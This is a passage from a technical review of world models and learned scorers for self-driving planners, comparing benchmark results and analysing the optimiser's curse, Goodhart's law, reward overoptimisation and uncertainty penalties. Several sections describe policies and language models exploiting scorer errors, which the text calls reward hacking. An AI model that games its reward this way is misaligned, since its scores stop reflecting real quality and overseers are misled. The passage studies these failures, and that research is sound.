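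To test the reward, Gao and colleagues added random offsets to the human trajectories in 1,500 scenes from the Waymo dataset, which Vista had not trained on. The average reward fell as the offsets grew, which is decent evidence that the reward tracks distance from human driving in an unfamiliar dataset. It is weaker evidence that the reward can be used to choose a trajectory, because a planner needs the right ranking within each scene, and an average over many scenes can fall smoothly while many individual rankings are wrong.

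### Learning a reward from simulated crashes

Human drivers rarely crash, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of what follows a bad action. If a world model trained only on these recordings is given a trajectory that leaves the road, it may instead generate a future in which the car stays on it. Even a perfect scorer would then give the trajectory a good score. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding bad driving from the CARLA simulator to the training data.

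Their data consists of about 4 million clips of online driving video, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips are hazardous. In these, a competent rule-based program drives for one second, and then another program takes over for four seconds. That program may turn, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate into the car ahead.

ReSim also has to predict ordinary traffic when nobody specifies a trajectory, so its training omits the trajectory from half of the NAVSIM clips. CARLA clips always include the trajectory, because without it the model might learn that cars sometimes swerve off the road for no reason.

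The simulated data from CARLA made ReSim's videos follow the given trajectory more closely. On Waymo scenes, Yang, Chitta and colleagues gave the model a human trajectory, generated a video and used another network to estimate the trajectory from the video. The average difference between the two trajectories was 1.18 without the CARLA data and 0.86 with it, compared with 1.89 for Vista. The estimating network's own error, measured on real video, is 0.58. For dangerous trajectories, the researchers instead asked 15 people to compare videos from the three models, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the trajectory.

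The scorer, Video2Reward, is trained separately on about 35,000 of the CARLA clips. A general-purpose image network, DINOv2, turns each frame into features, and a small network combines them over space and time into one number. Training adjusts this small network so that its output matches CARLA's infraction score for the clip. The simulator computes that score by rule, lowering it for collisions, traffic-light violations, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly.

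ReSim generates a realistic video of a trajectory in a real scene, and Video2Reward scores the trajectory from that video. Video2Reward learned only from computer graphics, so its scores for generated videos depend on DINOv2 producing similar features for a rendered crash and a generated one. The video covers only the front view, so a collision from the side or from behind may not appear in it.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues tested the combination on 300 NAVSIM scenes with two candidate trajectories each, one from TransFuser and one from LTF, a similar planner. They selected scenes in which one planner fails and the other succeeds, so a wrong choice loses almost the whole score. The PDMS values below are theirs. The last column is an estimate from those values, assuming that the gap between the good and the bad trajectory is about the same in every scene.

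| How the trajectory is chosen | PDMS | Right choices (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Always TransFuser | 47.7 | 50% |
| Always LTF | 47.2 | 50% |
| Average of the two planners | 66.8 | – |
| Vista's uncertainty reward | 59.2 | 63% |
| ReSim without CARLA data, with Video2Reward | 69.7 | 74% |
| ReSim with Video2Reward | 74.1 | 79% |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 | 100% |

The abstract of *ReSim* reports this as a 25 per cent improvement, but the gain over a single planner is about 26 points, or 55 per cent in relative terms. That gain applies only to scenes chosen because the planners disagree. The gain over a simple average of the two planners, which needs no world model, is 7.3 points. Vista's reward does worse than that average. ReSim's reward is clearly informative, but choosing by it still gives the wrong trajectory in about one scene in five, even with only two trajectories to choose from.

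### The cost of video

ReSim takes two minutes to generate a 4-second video on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, comparing 256 candidate trajectories one after another would take eight and a half hours, while WoTE compares the same number in under 20 milliseconds. Drive-WM uses 50 denoising passes per clip, so comparing its three candidates takes 150 passes.

Vista saves time by computing rewards from unfinished videos. The disagreement between predictions is already measurable after a few passes, so Gao and colleagues use ten passes for each of five noise samples. These 50 passes per candidate are no more than one complete video requires, and they found that half as many passes also gave usable rewards. Scoring 256 candidates with 50 passes each would still take 12,800 passes through a network with 1.6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn that putting Vista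 directly into cars could be unsafe because of its delays and random outcomes.

At these speeds, generated video is practical for comparing a few trajectories on a server, but not for choosing among hundreds in a moving car. Predicting compact features, as WoTE does, or generating the futures before the car drives can reduce the computation needed on the road.

### Learning from futures without scoring them

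A world model can help train a planner without a reward model. Wang, He and colleagues found that VAD's collision rate rose from 0.22 to 1.59 per cent when they moved the ego vehicle half a metre sideways. They used Drive-WM to generate camera views from such positions and trained VAD on them, with a path back into the lane as the correct answer. The collision rate fell to 0.91 per cent. This is still imitation learning, but it adds examples of recovery that the recordings rarely contain.

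LAW, a planner from 2025, predicts the features of a future camera image from the current features and the planned trajectory. *WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies this as self-supervised learning, because the correct answer comes from the recording. The prediction error trains the network to keep information about how the scene changes, which should also help with planning. LAW does not score trajectories, so it has no scorer to exploit. In the NAVSIM comparison by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, it reaches a PDMS of 84.6, slightly above TransFuser's 84.0.

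ReSim can also drive without a scorer, though slowly. It generates a video of one plausible future without being given a trajectory, and a second network estimates how the ego vehicle moved in the video. This method scored 86.6 on the same benchmark. The second network limits the result, since it reached only 90.8 even when given the real future video.

These methods avoid the errors of a reward model, but a planner trained this way still learns what drivers usually do and cannot learn when another trajectory would have been safer.

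### Reinforcement learning inside a world model

Reinforcement learning lets a planner try different trajectories and learn from their scores. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this inside a world model, where a collision harms nobody. It builds on Epona, a video world model that takes 100 denoising steps and about two seconds to generate each frame. A four-second trajectory takes eight frames, so a single trial would take about 16 seconds, and training requires a great many trials.

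DreamerAD reduces this by training the network to take larger denoising steps. The network takes two small steps, and training then adjusts it to cover the same distance in one, using the average direction of the two. Repeating this with ever larger steps produces a network that needs only one step per frame, which takes 0.03 seconds. The planner trained with it scored as well as one trained with 16 steps. DreamerAD also skips turning its features into images during training, although it can still produce images for inspecting an imagined future.

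DreamerAD's reward model uses these features to predict eight NAVSIM subscores for each half-second step up to four seconds. A trajectory that starts well but hits something after three seconds therefore gets a different series of scores from one that goes wrong immediately. The labels come from NAVSIM's simulator, as they do for WoTE.

Unlike WoTE, DreamerAD labels only trajectories that end near the human driver's. From a vocabulary of 8,192, it selects 256 that end within 10 metres of the human trajectory's end point along the road and 5 metres to the side, with a heading within 20 degrees. Yang, Zheng and colleagues restrict the set because their world model was trained on near-expert driving, and they expect it to predict false outcomes for trajectories further away.

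This is a sensible precaution, but it removes some useful labels. Suppose the human driver waits behind the van and moves 5 metres in four seconds. Overtaking at 8 metres a second would end 32 metres ahead, far outside the limit. The reward model therefore gets no label for overtaking in this scene, even if overtaking would cause a head-on collision. Its labels for overtaking come mainly from scenes in which the human overtook, and in most of those it was safe. Within the limits, the model can learn to recognise cutting in too early or passing too close, but it has less chance to learn when not to overtake at all.

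To train the planner, DreamerAD takes a group of vocabulary trajectories, some of them close to the planner's current output, and imagines and scores each one. It then uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares every trajectory with the rest of its group. The advantage of trajectory *i* with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Two further terms keep the planner close to the human trajectory and to a reference version of itself.

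Dividing by the standard deviation puts every scene on the same scale, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If four trajectories are about equally good, an error of 0.01 in the reward model can affect the planner as much as an error of 0.3 would in a scene where the choice matters.

Reinforcement learning raised EPDMS from Epona's 85.1 to 87.7. The no-collision subscore rose from 97.1 to 98.0 and drivable area compliance from 95.7 to 97.2, while progress fell slightly. As with WoTE, the labels and the test score come from the same simulator, which limits what the gain shows about driving in general.

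Yang, Zheng and colleagues also tried two other methods of sampling trajectories, which tend to produce jagged ones, and EPDMS fell to 86.6 and 87.0. They attribute this partly to hallucination. The scores fit that explanation, but jagged trajectories might be poor examples to learn from even with a perfect world model.

The reward model's contribution in this experiment is less clear. The simulator has already scored the 256 trajectories in each labelled scene, so one could apparently look up many of the scores instead of predicting them. The reward model would be more useful for recordings without labels. EPDMS was still 87.5 with only 20 per cent of the reward-training data, which is some evidence for this.

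### Distilling a slow planner into a fast one

WPT, by Jiang and colleagues, trains a large planner (the teacher) and transfers what it has learned to a smaller one (the student). The teacher proposes many trajectories and selects one using a reward model that predicts the same six rewards as WoTE's and combines them with almost the same formula.

The world model has a different role in WPT than in WoTE, which imagines a separate future for each candidate trajectory. In WPT's equations, the world model predicts one future from inputs such as the driving command and recent motion, and the reward model assesses every candidate against it. If the oncoming car passes the van at a steady speed in that future, it does so whether the trajectory being scored waits or overtakes. The reward model can still detect that the paths cross, but the forecast doesn't include any reaction to the ego vehicle's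 choice.

Jiang and colleagues also write that they construct the five simulation scores "in the predicted future world". If the labels depend on that prediction, they will not account for a car missing from it. The reward model would then learn to repeat the world model's mistake.

The student produces a single trajectory. It learns to match the teacher's internal planning features and the trajectory that the teacher's reward model scored highest. After training, the student runs without the teacher or the world model and is up to 4.9 times faster. The main reported results are a collision rate of 0.11 per cent in an open-loop test on nuScenes and a driving score of 79.23 in closed loop. These appear to be the teacher's results, since Jiang and colleagues say the student keeps most of the gains.

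A planner with one output can have the averaging problem of imitation learning, but the teacher may reduce it. Human drivers differ in when they overtake, while the teacher applies the same scoring to every scene, so its choices should be easier to predict from the camera images.

### When the scorer shapes the weights

When a scorer is used only in training, its random errors partly cancel across scenes because they push the planner's weights in different directions, but its systematic errors accumulate. If a reward model regularly overrates pulling out from behind parked vans, many scenes push the planner towards doing this. The planner may then pull out even in a scene where the reward model would have scored waiting higher.

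The planner also changes in response to the scores. Early in training, it proposes trajectories much like those of human drivers, which the reward model probably scores fairly accurately. Training then shifts it towards trajectories that score well, and these may include some unlike those the reward model was trained on. DreamerAD limits this shift with its restricted vocabulary and the two terms that constrain the planner. WPT's student has no comparable search because it copies the teacher's choices among the teacher's candidates, but it inherits the teacher's mistakes.

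Once the scorer is removed, the car has no separate check on its plan. If all 256 of WoTE's candidates have low predicted scores, a developer could use that as a warning. WPT's student outputs its one trajectory however badly the teacher would have scored it. Corrections also take longer, because correcting DreamerAD's reward model would require training the planner again, whereas Li and colleagues could change WoTE's reward weights and observe different driving without retraining.

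Removing the scorer does have advantages besides speed. The reward model can be large and slow, and engineers can examine its scores before the planner goes into a car. They can also test the finished planner with measures not used in its training, which would be more informative than another NAVSIM score.

The table compares the designs, with WoTE for reference. "Driving time" means the method is designed to choose trajectories as the car drives, even if researchers have only tested it on recordings.

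| Design | Imagined future | Source of the reward labels | Where it is used | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | BEV features, separate for each candidate | NAVSIM's rules and distance from the human trajectory | Driving time | 18.7 ms for 256 candidates |
| Drive-WM | Video from six cameras | No labels; a fixed formula applied to detector output | Driving time | 50 denoising passes per clip |
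| Vista | Partly denoised front-camera video | No labels; agreement between its own predictions | Proposed for driving time | 50 passes per candidate |
| ReSim with Video2Reward | Front-camera video | CARLA's infraction score | Choosing between planners' trajectories | 2 minutes per candidate |
| LAW | Features of a future camera image | None; it gives no scores | Training | No scoring cost |
| DreamerAD | Features from a video model | NAVSIM's rules, only near the human trajectory | Training | 0.03 s per imagined frame |
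| WPT | Features of one future, shared by all candidates | NAVSIM-style rules and distance from the human trajectory | Training of the student | Student up to 4.9 times faster |

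## Why the highest predicted score can be wrong

A scorer can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the trajectory the planner selects, because picking the highest score favours trajectories that the scorer overrates.

### Three errors in one score

Write *F* for the future that the training simulator produces when the ego vehicle follows trajectory τ, *L* for the label that the simulator's rules give it, and *Q* for the quality of the driving that would really result. The error of a predicted score then splits into three parts:

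$$R(W,\tau)-Q=\underbrace{R(W,\tau)-R(F,\tau)}_{\text{forecast error}}+\underbrace{R(F,\tau)-L}_{\text{scoring error}}+\underbrace{L-Q}_{\text{label error}}.$$

Suppose the planner predicts a score of 0.90 for overtaking the van. If the world model had put the oncoming car in the right place, the reward model would have returned 0.75, so the forecast error is 0.15. The simulator's label is 0.70, so the scoring error is 0.05. But in the simulator, the oncoming car brakes in time. On a real road its driver would have to swerve, and a fair judge would give the manoeuvre 0.40. The label error is therefore 0.30, and the total error is 0.50.

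With unlimited data and an ideal network, *W* would return *F* and *R* would return *L*. This would eliminate the forecast and scoring errors but leave the label error unchanged, because training never uses *Q*. However, predictions of the label would still be wrong in individual scenes, because sensors don't show everything. If a pedestrian may be standing behind the van, the best possible prediction is the average label over all scenes that look the same. Such predictions are right on average, even for the trajectory with the highest score.

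Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, isolated one label error in PDMS, its failure to account for driving direction. They shifted trajectories sideways into the opposite lane without changing their speed. In all 42 matched pairs, both trajectories avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road and made nearly equal progress. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the mean difference in PDMS was about 0.00002. EPDMS corrects this particular error.

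Fixed thresholds also hide differences between trajectories. Zhu and colleagues found that planners failed the comfort test in only 0.14 per cent of cases, so this subscore rarely distinguishes between trajectories. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates from the planner DiffusionDrive v2 tied for the best PDMS but differed in how much their heading jittered. A perfect predictor of PDMS would give these candidates the same score, even though some were smoother than others.

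A label error can do more harm when the scorer learns its labels more accurately. If the formula that produces the labels gives a wrong-way trajectory a slightly higher score for progress, a scorer that has learned the formula perfectly will always pick that trajectory, while a noisy scorer will pick it only by chance.

### The optimiser's curse

Forecast and scoring errors can make the highest score misleading even when they average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They wrote about business decisions, but the result applies to any choice among options with imperfect estimates.

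Take 256 candidates of the same true quality *q*. The predicted score of candidate *i* is $q+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. No single candidate is overrated on average. But the planner takes the largest score, and the largest of 256 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.83. The expected overrating of the winner is

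$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big]=2.83\times 0.05\approx 0.14.$$

If every candidate's true score is 0.80, the winner's predicted score will be about 0.94, or 0.14 too high. This error grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a vocabulary of 8,192 would raise it only to about 0.19.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when candidates clearly differ in quality, because the highest score is then more likely to belong to a good candidate. For three options, Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they lie three apart. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

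In the example with 256 equal candidates, overrating the winner does no harm on the road, because any other choice would have been just as good. More generally, if the true qualities and the errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors are equally large for all candidates, adding candidates still improves the choice on average, though its true quality rises more slowly than its score. The inflated score does harm when a developer takes it at face value. For example, a car programmed to slow down whenever the best score falls below 0.85 would slow down too rarely.

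The choice itself suffers when some scores are less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls unreliable estimates further. With a prior mean *m*, a prior standard deviation *v*, and a predicted score *r* whose error has standard deviation σ, the corrected score is

$$\hat q=m+\frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2}\,(r-m).$$

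Let *m* be 0.70 and *v* be 0.10. Waiting behind the van has a predicted score of 0.85 with σ = 0.03, because the training data contain many waiting cars. Overtaking has a predicted score of 0.92 with σ = 0.15. The corrected scores are 0.84 for waiting and 0.77 for overtaking, so waiting now ranks higher.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that explains the correction, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. That objection applies to driving too. The correction also needs a value of σ for every candidate, and σ is hardest to estimate for unusual trajectories, where the correction matters most.

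### When some of the candidates would crash

An average overrating of 0.14 says little about safety, for which the rare large errors matter. Suppose that six of the 256 candidates would end in a crash, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of outscoring every safe candidate. If these chances are independent, the planner picks a crash with probability

$$1-0.98^{6}\approx 0.11.$$

With 60 such candidates the probability is $1-0.98^{60}$, or about 70 per cent. Tested on one crash candidate at a time, the scorer would be right 98 times out of 100, but a planner that uses it would crash in most scenes of this kind. This formula somewhat overestimates the probability even if the scorer's errors are independent, because all the crash candidates compete with the same best safe score. When that score happens to be low, several of them beat it at once.

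Real scoring errors are unlikely to be independent. If a network misestimates the brightness of a scene, it may overrate all 256 trajectories by the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected overrating of the top-scoring trajectory is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At ρ = 0.9, it would be about 0.045 instead of 0.14.

The dangerous candidates can also share an error that does not affect the safe ones. Suppose all 60 crash candidates pull out from behind the van, and in one scene in fifty the scorer fails to detect the oncoming car. All 60 outscore the safe candidates in that scene, and none does in the other 49. The probability of a crash is then 2 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if the errors were independent. But when the error occurs, the 60 highest-scoring candidates would all crash, so comparing the winner with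 its closest rivals would not reveal the error. It could also return whenever a similar car approaches in similar light.

Neighbouring trajectories in a large vocabulary differ by centimetres, so their predicted scores probably share most of their errors. This may be part of why WoTE could go from 256 to 1,024 candidates without more collisions.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is a special case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Its examples come from other fields, but each mechanism has a counterpart in driving.

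Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for quality also selects for noise in the score, as in the example of the 256 equal candidates. If two ways to follow the car ahead are equally good, the planner chooses the one that the network happens to score too high.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. NAVSIM's simulator moves the ego vehicle with a simplified model whose tyres never slip. This hardly matters at moderate speeds, but a search for more progress may find a fast swerve that works cleanly in simulation and would make a real car slide on a wet road.

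Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation without acting on its cause. In recordings, cars that move into the oncoming lane almost always get back safely, because their drivers moved out only when they saw a gap. A reward model trained on these recordings might score cars in the oncoming lane as safe. A planner that relies on this score may then pull out when there is no gap.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Suppose a planner scores well by keeping a generous distance from the car in front. Once local drivers learn that it always brakes to restore this distance, they can cut in at will. The scorer's training recordings would contain little of this behaviour, since they show traffic around human drivers.

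Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional form is unavoidable as long as the measure is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, calls it the easiest form to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. These claims are compatible because a Bayesian correction removes the average overrating but not the noise, so the planner will still sometimes pick the wrong trajectory. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal form harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Tests on ordinary trajectories can measure how noisy a driving scorer is, but they contain few of the extreme trajectories that a harder search would find.

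### Overoptimisation curves

Goodhart's law is often drawn as a curve in which true quality rises at first, levels off, and may finally fall as a system searches harder for a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They took one scorer as the "gold standard", trained a reward model on its scores, and optimised a language model against that reward model. According to the summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the gold-standard score followed a Goodhart curve, which became less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.

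This set-up resembles a planner whose reward model learns from NAVSIM's formula, with the same formula used as the gold standard. Such an experiment can reveal forecast and scoring errors but not label errors, because the labels come from the gold standard itself.

Language models also use the planner's decision rule. In best-of-N, the model generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, still describes learned reward models as prone to overfitting and to reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in an unintended way.

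Very rare scoring errors are enough to bend the curve downwards. For example, a scorer might be exactly right about 99.5 per cent of candidates, with the true quality of these candidates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 0.5 per cent would crash, so their true quality is 0, but the scorer gives them a 1. The planner draws some candidates at random and picks the one with the highest score.

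| Candidates | Average predicted score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

True quality peaks at about 14 candidates and then falls, but the predicted score keeps rising, so someone looking only at predicted scores would not notice the decline.

The decline would not occur if the errors were normally distributed, so the shape of the error distribution matters as much as its width. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Which one applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Harm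 is more likely when the tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work without assuming independence, which brings the theory closer to driving, where a scorer's errors are probably largest for the most dangerous trajectories.

### When a proxy first helps and then harms

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically for policies trained by reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the set of achievable frequencies is a convex shape with flat sides. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

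A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let *x* be a planner's progress and *y* its clearance from other road users. Neither can be negative, and *x* + *y* can't exceed 1, so once the sum reaches 1, more progress means less clearance. The true reward is *x* + 2*y*, but the developer trains on the proxy 2*x* + *y*.

| Stage of training | Progress *x* | Clearance *y* | Proxy 2*x* + *y* | True reward *x* + 2*y* |
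|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| At the limit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| End | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy reward and the true reward increase in directions 37 degrees apart. Until the planner reaches the limit, it improves both clearance and progress, so the true reward rises with the proxy. After that, the planner can raise the proxy only by moving along the limit, where it gains progress but loses clearance, and the true reward falls.

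The true reward therefore rises and then falls when the angle between the two rewards meets two conditions. It must be below 90 degrees, so that a policy starting away from the limits improves at first, and large enough that one of the limits turns the policy in a direction that lowers the true reward. In this example, the decline disappears once the proxy gives clearance at least as much weight as progress, which brings the two rewards to within about 18 degrees of each other. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and no amount of training on the proxy lowers the true reward.

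Karwowski and colleagues looked for overoptimisation in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for driving.

### Penalising uncertainty

If scores mislead most where the models are most uncertain, a planner could avoid those situations. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) tested this idea on 45 minutes of recordings from cameras above Interstate 80, with 5,596 car trajectories. They trained a world model to predict a small map of the surrounding traffic from the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering. Then they froze the model and trained a policy on its predictions,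 penalizing the policy for coming close to other cars and for overlapping lane markings.

To measure the world model's uncertainty, they ran it several times on the same input, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. This technique is known as dropout. The uncertainty *U* is the total variance of the resulting predictions, and the policy learns to minimise

$$\sum_{t}\big[C(\hat s_t)+\lambda\,U(\hat s_t)\big],$$

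where $\hat s_t$ is the predicted situation at step *t*, *C* is its driving cost, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A test drive counts as a success if the car reaches the end of the road section without a collision and without leaving the road.

| Policy | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Success rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081 | 0% | 14.9 m |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5% | 168.8 m |

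The policy without the penalty had a lower predicted cost than the policy with it, but it never finished a drive. Holding speed and direction constant would have succeeded 16 per cent of the time. Henaff and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised policy had learned to exploit errors in the world model by choosing actions that led to falsely optimistic predictions.

The policy with the penalty still failed in more than a quarter of the drives. The other cars replayed their recorded motion and did not try to avoid the car driven by the policy, which probably made the test harder than real traffic. The policy also received the true positions of nearby cars instead of camera images, so the experiment did not test the effect of perception errors.

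The penalty discourages every unfamiliar action, including those needed in an emergency, and someone has to choose λ. In this experiment, predictions were repeated only during training. A planner that compares candidates as it drives would have to repeat them for each candidate, so five runs for each of 256 candidates would require 1,280 imagined futures per decision.

### Pessimism and its price

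Henaff and colleagues trained their policy from fixed recordings, which is called offline reinforcement learning. They explain that an agent that can try things out corrects its overly optimistic predictions, because it visits the situations that falsely look promising and learns from them. An agent trained only from recordings can't correct its predictions this way.

Offline methods can compensate for this with pessimism, which means rating an action by a low but still plausible value instead of the best estimate. A simple rule subtracts two standard deviations of the estimated error from each score. In the van example, this lowers the score for waiting from 0.85 to 0.79 and the score for overtaking from 0.92 to 0.62. The Bayesian correction, which is meant to give the most accurate estimate rather than a deliberately low one, also scored waiting higher, but by a smaller margin.

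The early-stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues applies pessimism to training. A developer states the largest angle θ by which the proxy might differ from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy, divided by the gain in the proxy's own direction, falls below sin θ. With θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 0.6. In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is 1 up to the limit and about 0.32 afterwards, so training stops at the limit with a true reward of 1.4.

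In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any admissible true reward would fall, even if most others would still rise. If the stated angle is too small, the rule may protect no better than ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, which for a driving score would mean having people assess many different drives.

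Pessimism can also cause problems. A planner that always assumes the worst plausible behavior from an oncoming driver may never pass the van, and a car that stands still in traffic for no visible reason creates risks too.

### Staying near human trajectories

A planner can also avoid unreliable scores by favoring trajectories close to human driving, as WoTE does with its imitation reward. This requires no uncertainty estimate and keeps the candidates where the scorer is most reliable, but it leaves fewer to choose from.

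Henaff and colleagues compared their uncertainty penalty with training a policy to match the recorded trajectories over many predicted steps. With one type of world model, matching the recordings succeeded in 63.7 per cent of drives and the penalty in 69.1 per cent. Ordinary imitation of single actions succeeded in only 7.3 per cent. But with a world model that samples from several possible futures, the success rate for matching the recordings fell to 4.6 per cent, while the penalty still reached 71.8 per cent.

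A planner that stays close to human drivers' trajectories gives up better manoeuvres. Staying close also doesn't limit how wrong a trajectory's score can be, since a path that clips the van may still lie close to the human's.

The equivalent for language models is the KL penalty, which grows as a model's outputs drift from those it gave before optimisation. The title of a paper cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* states that such a penalty "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification". Penalising distance from human behaviour is likely to be a weak safeguard against rare, very large scoring errors in driving too.

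### Errors that all the models share

Uncertainty estimates usually rest on disagreement. A developer trains several networks, or switches off different parts of one, and treats the spread of their predictions as a measure of how wrong they might be. Write the prediction of network *k* as

$$r_k=Q+b+e_k,$$

where *b* is an error that all the networks share and $e_k$ is the network's own. The spread depends only on the $e_k$, because *b* is the same in every prediction. Suppose *b* is 0.30 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of five networks would still be too high by about 0.30, while their spread would suggest an uncertainty of a few hundredths.

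Networks trained on the same data share errors. Recordings of competent drivers contain few crashes, so all five networks may fail to predict one. If oncoming cars in the simulator always brake in time, all five learn to predict that they will. Dropout probably makes this worse, since its variants are parts of a single trained network. Henaff and colleagues add that methods of this family can underestimate uncertainty because they settle on one explanation of the data when several would fit.

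A search can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. Among thousands of high-scoring candidates, the uncertainty penalty removes only those whose errors it detects. Bad candidates with falsely low uncertainty remain, and the planner can still choose one of them.

Adding more networks of the same kind improves the estimate of the individual errors but does not change *b*. Networks trained on different recordings or simulators would share fewer forecast errors, but they would still have the same label error if the same formula produced their labels. For example, five accurate predictors of PDMS would all score the wrong-way trajectories constructed by Zhu and colleagues as high as the ones in the correct lane.

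## Benchmark comparisons: does imagining the future help?

WoTE predicts a future for each candidate trajectory and scores 88.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 86.5 for Hydra-MDP, which doesn't predict futures. But DrivoR, a newer planner that also works without predicted futures, scores 94.6. These planners differ in many other ways, so experiments that turn forecasting on and off within one planner provide better evidence.

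### Scoring without a world model

Hydra-MDP (2024) established the common design for scorers of this kind. Like WoTE's reward model, it learns from labels that NAVSIM's rules produce, in this case for each of its 8,192 fixed trajectories. Several small output networks, called heads, each predict one subscore, and another predicts which trajectories resemble the human driver's. Wang and colleagues describe this as distillation from human and rule-based teachers.

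Such a scorer has no world model, but it still learns about the future. A trajectory's collision label depends on where traffic moves over the next four seconds, so the network has to anticipate that motion to predict the label. A world model makes the forecast explicit, so developers can also train it against future scenes.

GTRS (2025) pairs a large vocabulary with stronger image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into features. A version with three large encoders scores 49.4 EPDMS on navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), subtitled "Scoring is All You Need", reports a planner that reaches a PDMS of 92.0 and an EPDMS of 90.1 on navtest, the standard test set.

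*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, which generates its own candidate trajectories. An image encoder compresses each of four camera images into 16 vectors. One network proposes trajectories from these 64 vectors, and a second network scores each proposal using only its coordinates and the same vectors. The scorer's training signal does not reach the proposal network, so the proposals don't adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

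For a label *y* and a prediction *p*, each of DrivoR's scoring heads minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$\ell=-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big].$$

A trajectory that hits another car has a collision label of 0. Predicting 0.9 for it gives a loss of 2.30, while predicting 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. The loss weights every proposal equally, although the car follows only the one with the highest total score.

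| Planner | Explicit forecast | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | No | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| WoTE | Yes | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| DriveFuture | Yes | 98.8 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 84.2 | 90.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | No | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| DrivoR, standard training data | No | 98.9 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 89.1 | 93.1 |
| DrivoR, with added simulated data | No | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
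| Human driver | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

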